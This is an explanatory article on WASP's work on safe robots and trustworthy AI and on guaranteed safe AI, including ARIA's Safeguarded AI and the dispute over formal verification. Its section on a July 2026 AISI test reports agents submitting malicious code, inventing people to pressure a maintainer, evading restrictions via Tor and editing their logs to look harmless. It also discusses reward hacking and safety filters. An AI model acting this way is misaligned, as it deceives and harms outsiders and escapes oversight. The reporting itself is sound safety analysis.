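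DISCOWER has since come closer to its goal of three robots moving together. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) describes tests with three free-flyers in an area of about 4.1 by 3.0 metres. Each robot planned using only its own information and what the others sent it.

These are real demonstrations, but under favorable conditions. The robots moved in only two dimensions, and in the 2025 tests overhead cameras tracked them to within a millimetre, so they did not face the kind of sensor error that makes the filter fail at the wall. Their controllers were optimization programs rather than neural networks, so the demonstrations did not test Sidrane's proofs.

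For underwater work, KTH has built a tank that holds 9 × 5 × 3 metres of water, partly with WASP money. *Marinarium* (Torroba, Dörner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a step between simulation and the open sea, where tests are expensive and the weather varies. Cameras track robots in the water and in the air above it. The researchers use these recordings to learn how real motion differs from simulated motion, then add that difference to the simulator. They have also used underwater vehicles as stand-ins for spacecraft.

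### Learning how much distance to keep

Somebody has to choose safety distances such as the 0.5 metres at the wall. A drone needs a larger distance if it reacts slowly or if people move unpredictably, but if the distance is too large, it can't get past anyone. In WARA Public Safety, the arena for rescue work, researchers let a drone learn the distance from experience.

The drone flew between points near the ground while people walked in the same area. It measured distances with a laser scanner and treated each moving person as an ellipsoid that it must not enter. It learned only the size of the ellipsoid. It started with a cautious size that the researchers knew to be safe, then tried others that might make the flight faster, as long as the estimated risk of violating the safety requirement stayed low enough.

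The demonstration worked, but it was a small test that involved only one learned number. The drone was only required to avoid contact with a probability above 99%. That would be far too weak for routine flights among people, because a drone that barely met the requirement could hit someone about once in every hundred flights.

In medicine, even cautious trial and error on people is unacceptable. Tumova leads a WASP industrial PhD project, running from 2022 to 2027, with Elekta, a Swedish maker of radiotherapy machines. It concerns safe reinforcement learning for adapting radiotherapy in real time according to the dose. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A robot that gets too close to a wall can reverse, but radiation can't be taken back, so the dose that a healthy organ may still receive can only fall. The controller therefore has to plan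 for the whole treatment from the start.

### Do people feel safe around a provably safe robot?

If a person stands where the wall was, the robot with α = 1 approaches at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 metres away and stops half a metre short. The robot with α = 0.5 approaches at up to half that speed. Both meet the same specification, but the person may well find the faster one alarming.

Tumova and Iolanda Leite, who studies social robots at KTH, worked on this problem from 2019 to 2021 in the WASP project CorSA (Correct-by-design and Socially Acceptable autonomy). They continue the work in the NEST project PerCorSo. KTH describes its aim as behavior that is guaranteed to be safe and that people also perceive as safe. Tumova told WASP that safety is "something that I can prove or disprove", while for Leite it may mean perceived safety.

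In one PerCorSo experiment, Rebecca Stower and Anna Gautier asked people to stack a tower of blocks with robot arms. Each person worked with two robots, one that was always mediocre and one that was sometimes great and sometimes poor. The researchers wanted to know whether people would take a chance on the unpredictable robot. They found that trust depended on the robot's behavior and on whether people expected it to succeed. People were more willing to take a risk with a robot that had consistently performed well, even when the task could fail completely. WASP does not report how many people took part or how large the effect was.

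Ermanno Bartoli, a doctoral student in the project, studied how long people are willing to wait for a robot that plays a waiter and answers questions about the menu. The interaction went better with the fastest robot than with the slowest. This matters for safety methods because checking an action takes time. People would notice a planner that pauses for several seconds, though not a filter that needs 5 milliseconds.

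Both studies are about trust, but neither compared a robot with a safety proof to one without, so they don't show whether people perceive provably safe behavior as safe. Trust can also be misplaced, since people may feel comfortable with a robot whose sensor readings are wrong.

A study in the public-safety arena looked at whether sixteen participants noticed danger while remotely supervising an unmanned boat. They used traditional navigation tools, a 3D view on a laptop and the same view in virtual reality. They were significantly better at detecting and handling potentially harmful situations with virtual reality than with the traditional tools. The group was small and the surrounding ships were simulated, so the result may not carry over to a real operator at sea.

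## How does this work relate to research on the safety of advanced AI?

Whether people trust a robot is one part of what WASP calls trustworthy AI, an umbrella term for AI that is robust, safe, fair, transparent and under human control. WASP has a network, or "area cluster", for researchers interested in it. WASP's *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects* lists safety, verification, fairness, explainable AI and human control among the cluster's interests, so the proofs about tree ensembles and the research on discrimination both count as work on trustworthy AI. WASP also says that the main barrier to wider use of AI is no longer just the technology but its "perceived trustworthiness", which is a weaker goal than safety.

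Amir Payberah, a computer scientist at KTH, leads the cluster, which is more of a discussion forum than a research group. Its regular activity is a monthly online book club about equity and justice in AI, followed by a virtual *fika*, the Swedish coffee break.

WASP also teaches the subject to doctoral students. Computer scientists from Umeå and law lecturers from Uppsala helped teach its course *Ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI and autonomous systems 2024*. In a course evaluation, WASP (2025) reported that students liked the two-day format and the sessions on policy writing and data protection. A few felt that a strong emphasis on AI had displaced the ethical and societal questions the course was meant to cover.

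Umeå University does much of the research, and lists responsible AI, human-AI interaction and explainable AI among its WASP fields. Kary Främling, for example, develops ways to explain the results and recommendations of AI systems. WASP also funded Virginia Dignum's professorship. She said in WASP's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* that the post would make it possible to study AI's "societal, ethical and cultural impact".

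Umeå University says its responsible AI group studies how people negotiate with, trust and cooperate with autonomous programs. The group is also developing formal theories of how a program could consider social practices when deciding what to do. Dignum's AI Policy Lab studies how AI policy and society affect each other. The university says the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation pays for part of the lab, but this doesn't make the lab a WASP project, because the foundation funds many things besides WASP.

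### WASP-HS is a different program

The foundation also helps fund WASP-HS (Humanities and Society). Uppsala University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software program* describes the focus of WASP-HS as the ethical, economic, social and legal aspects of AI and its effects on the labor market. Two other Wallenberg foundations share the cost, according to Umeå University's *WASP-HS*. Umeå coordinates the program, and its director is Christofer Edling, a sociologist at Lund.

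WASP and WASP-HS are easy to confuse because some people work in both. Dignum directed WASP-HS in 2024 while holding a professorship that WASP had funded. Helena Lindgren, now co-director of WASP-HS, was in WASP's management group for AI research in early 2024.

WASP-HS funds research that WASP mostly doesn't. Umeå University's *AI and cultural memory in focus for new research cluster* (2025) announced a cluster on cultural heritage, one of five new five-year clusters. Another WASP-HS cluster, Örebro University's *The Rule of AI*, is closer to safety. Its researchers study how governments regulate AI and how AI changes the work of regulators, who may one day have to decide whether a proof is good enough to allow an autonomous vehicle on the road.

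### Where WASP and alignment research overlap

Research on the safety of advanced AI is mostly about general-purpose models, such as language models that write software and act on the internet. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The field used to be closer to robotics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, four of which are useful to compare with WASP's research.

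Two of the four are close to WASP's work. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without trying anything disastrous. The cleaning robot may try different ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. WASP's drone did something similar when it learned how far to stay from people. Distributional shift means a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained in, as when a robot trained in offices has to clean a factory. KTH's researchers face this problem when their free-flyers behave differently on a real floor than in simulation.

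The overlap is smaller for reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. A sliding door that never moves likewise meets its specification without doing what its designers wanted. But most of the WASP projects on verification and control start from a specification that an engineer has already written and focus on how to meet it.

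Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking everything it does would take too much time or skill. WASP's study of people supervising an unmanned boat was about oversight, but a person could understand everything the boat did. A person may not be able to understand everything written by a program that produces a million lines of code overnight.

The strongest language models are also many orders of magnitude larger than the networks of up to 200 ReLU units for which Sidrane and Tumova computed reachable sets. Even with unlimited computing power, a robustness proof would establish little about a language model. Nobody has specified the set of harmless answers to every question, so it is unclear what to prove.

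WASP's trustworthy-AI cluster does not list alignment among its interests, though "human control" could include it. Resilient, safe AI, a topic in the NEST Futures call, could also include it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) connects the two fields most closely. It proposes giving advanced AI the kind of guarantee that engineers can give a sliding door. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model and the specification play the same roles as they did for the door, and the verifier supplies the proof.

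The world model only has to cover the possible effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, include more behavior than can really occur, as a precaution. Reachability software does this when it encloses the true set of states in a box.

The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and it can use several world models. Suppose engineers have three models of how pedestrians behave, under which a robot's risk of hitting someone is at most 1, 2 and 10 in a million, respectively. If the engineers don't know which model is right, they can guarantee only 10 in a million. If they give the models weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the limit falls to 0.5 + 0.6 + 2 = 3.1 in a million. But the reliability of this lower limit depends on the weights, which the verifier can't check.

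### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The main attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

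The plan has changed a great deal. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialized machine learning, but Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. ARIA cancelled that part of the plan and put the money into tools for modelling and proof.

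It then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This is a serious setback for the original idea, because a gatekeeper can do little about a model that anyone can run without one.

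The program, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, set a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carried people.

The pivot has moved Safeguarded AI away from WASP's specialty, but the two still share a lot of mathematics. Ammann lists control barrier functions among the certificates that the new tools should handle. Possible applications include medical devices, spacecraft, and robots that work around people, all of which WASP researchers study. Ammann also describes certifying a main controller together with a monitor and a backup, a setup with much the same purpose as a safety filter.

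The programs share mathematics but don't necessarily work together. ARIA's *Funded projects* names the leaders of 22 theory projects, and none is listed at a Swedish institution. Two are at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The list doesn't name every team member, so there may be Swedish participants.

### A model that attacked a real software project

A case from July 2026 shows how far the approach might reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

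In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with the Anthropic model Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

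Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But that mistake can't explain all of the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed.

To guarantee that this could not happen, an engineer would naturally specify that the agent must never deceive or harm anyone outside the test. The engineer would then need a world model that includes the maintainer and records what the maintainer believes about the invented people, and no one knows how to build such a model.

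The engineer could cautiously assume that the maintainer might approve anything. Every submission that might contain malicious code would then be unsafe. Since no verifier can recognize all malicious code, the only provably safe policy would be to submit nothing.

This suggests a narrower specification, in which the agent may download files from approved sites and send out only the download requests. The state then consists only of the open connections and the next message, and the world model describes the network equipment. A filter could check each message before it leaves, much as the filter at the wall checked each command to the robot. It would have blocked the malicious code and the invented accounts. It would also have blocked Tor, the anonymity network the agent used to get around restrictions, because Tor would not be on the list of approved sites.

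Even this is harder than it looks. The filter has to distinguish reading from writing, because one website may host both useful tools and other people's projects. An agent could also hide information in its download requests. The proof also assumes that all traffic goes through the filter, which somebody would have to check on the actual machines.

The great advantage of a filter is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgment, which was poor here. AISI researchers replayed the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). The model often concluded that its targets were simulated people, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

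AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

AISI is introducing finer network controls and live monitoring of its tests. These resemble a safety filter, but without a proof. They limit what a badly aligned model can do but don't make it better aligned. AISI (2026) treats limiting a model and aligning it as separate problems, and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

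### The dispute over formal verification

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think its supporters greatly underestimate how hard it is to model the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

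Dickson thinks biology is much harder. Supporters of verification have proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof that they can't make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure the starting state of all of them either.

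A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a much stronger proposal than the one actually made. The supporters' examples include a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. For that, the engineer would check orders against a list and wouldn't need to simulate a body. The reply is right about that example, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen, because it wouldn't be on the list. The filter for AISI's agents involves the same trade-off, since it can be proved to work because it covers connections and leaves out deception.

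Dickson also writes that most supporters expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. That is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows a limit on the probability of harm. But such a limit holds only if the world model is right, so Dickson's main objection still applies.

Dickson also objects that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the model that answers is the one the proof covers. Ammann considers this one of the programme's open problems and hopes that methods from cryptography and secure computing will help.

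Supporters have a stronger reply about the work that proofs require. AI systems now write proofs of hard theorems that a small, trusted program can check step by step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described a small example in which a neural network had learned to add numbers and an automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it forbids selling drugs without them.

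Addition is an unusually favorable case because everyone agrees on exactly what the right answer is. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted it would help nearly as much with models and specifications, and progress since then fits that view fairly well. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise welcomes AI tools for verified software but says they are no substitute for working on AI safety.

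An AI that is good at writing proofs can make a weak specification more dangerous. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for code that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. Code that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can prove that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A missing requirement like this is easy to notice for a list but could be very hard to notice for a power grid.

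Ammann agrees that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and research on how to choose an acceptable level of risk when those affected disagree. Control engineers cannot settle the question of acceptable risk on their own, and the researchers at Umeå and in WASP-HS who study AI and society may have as much to contribute to it as those who write proofs.
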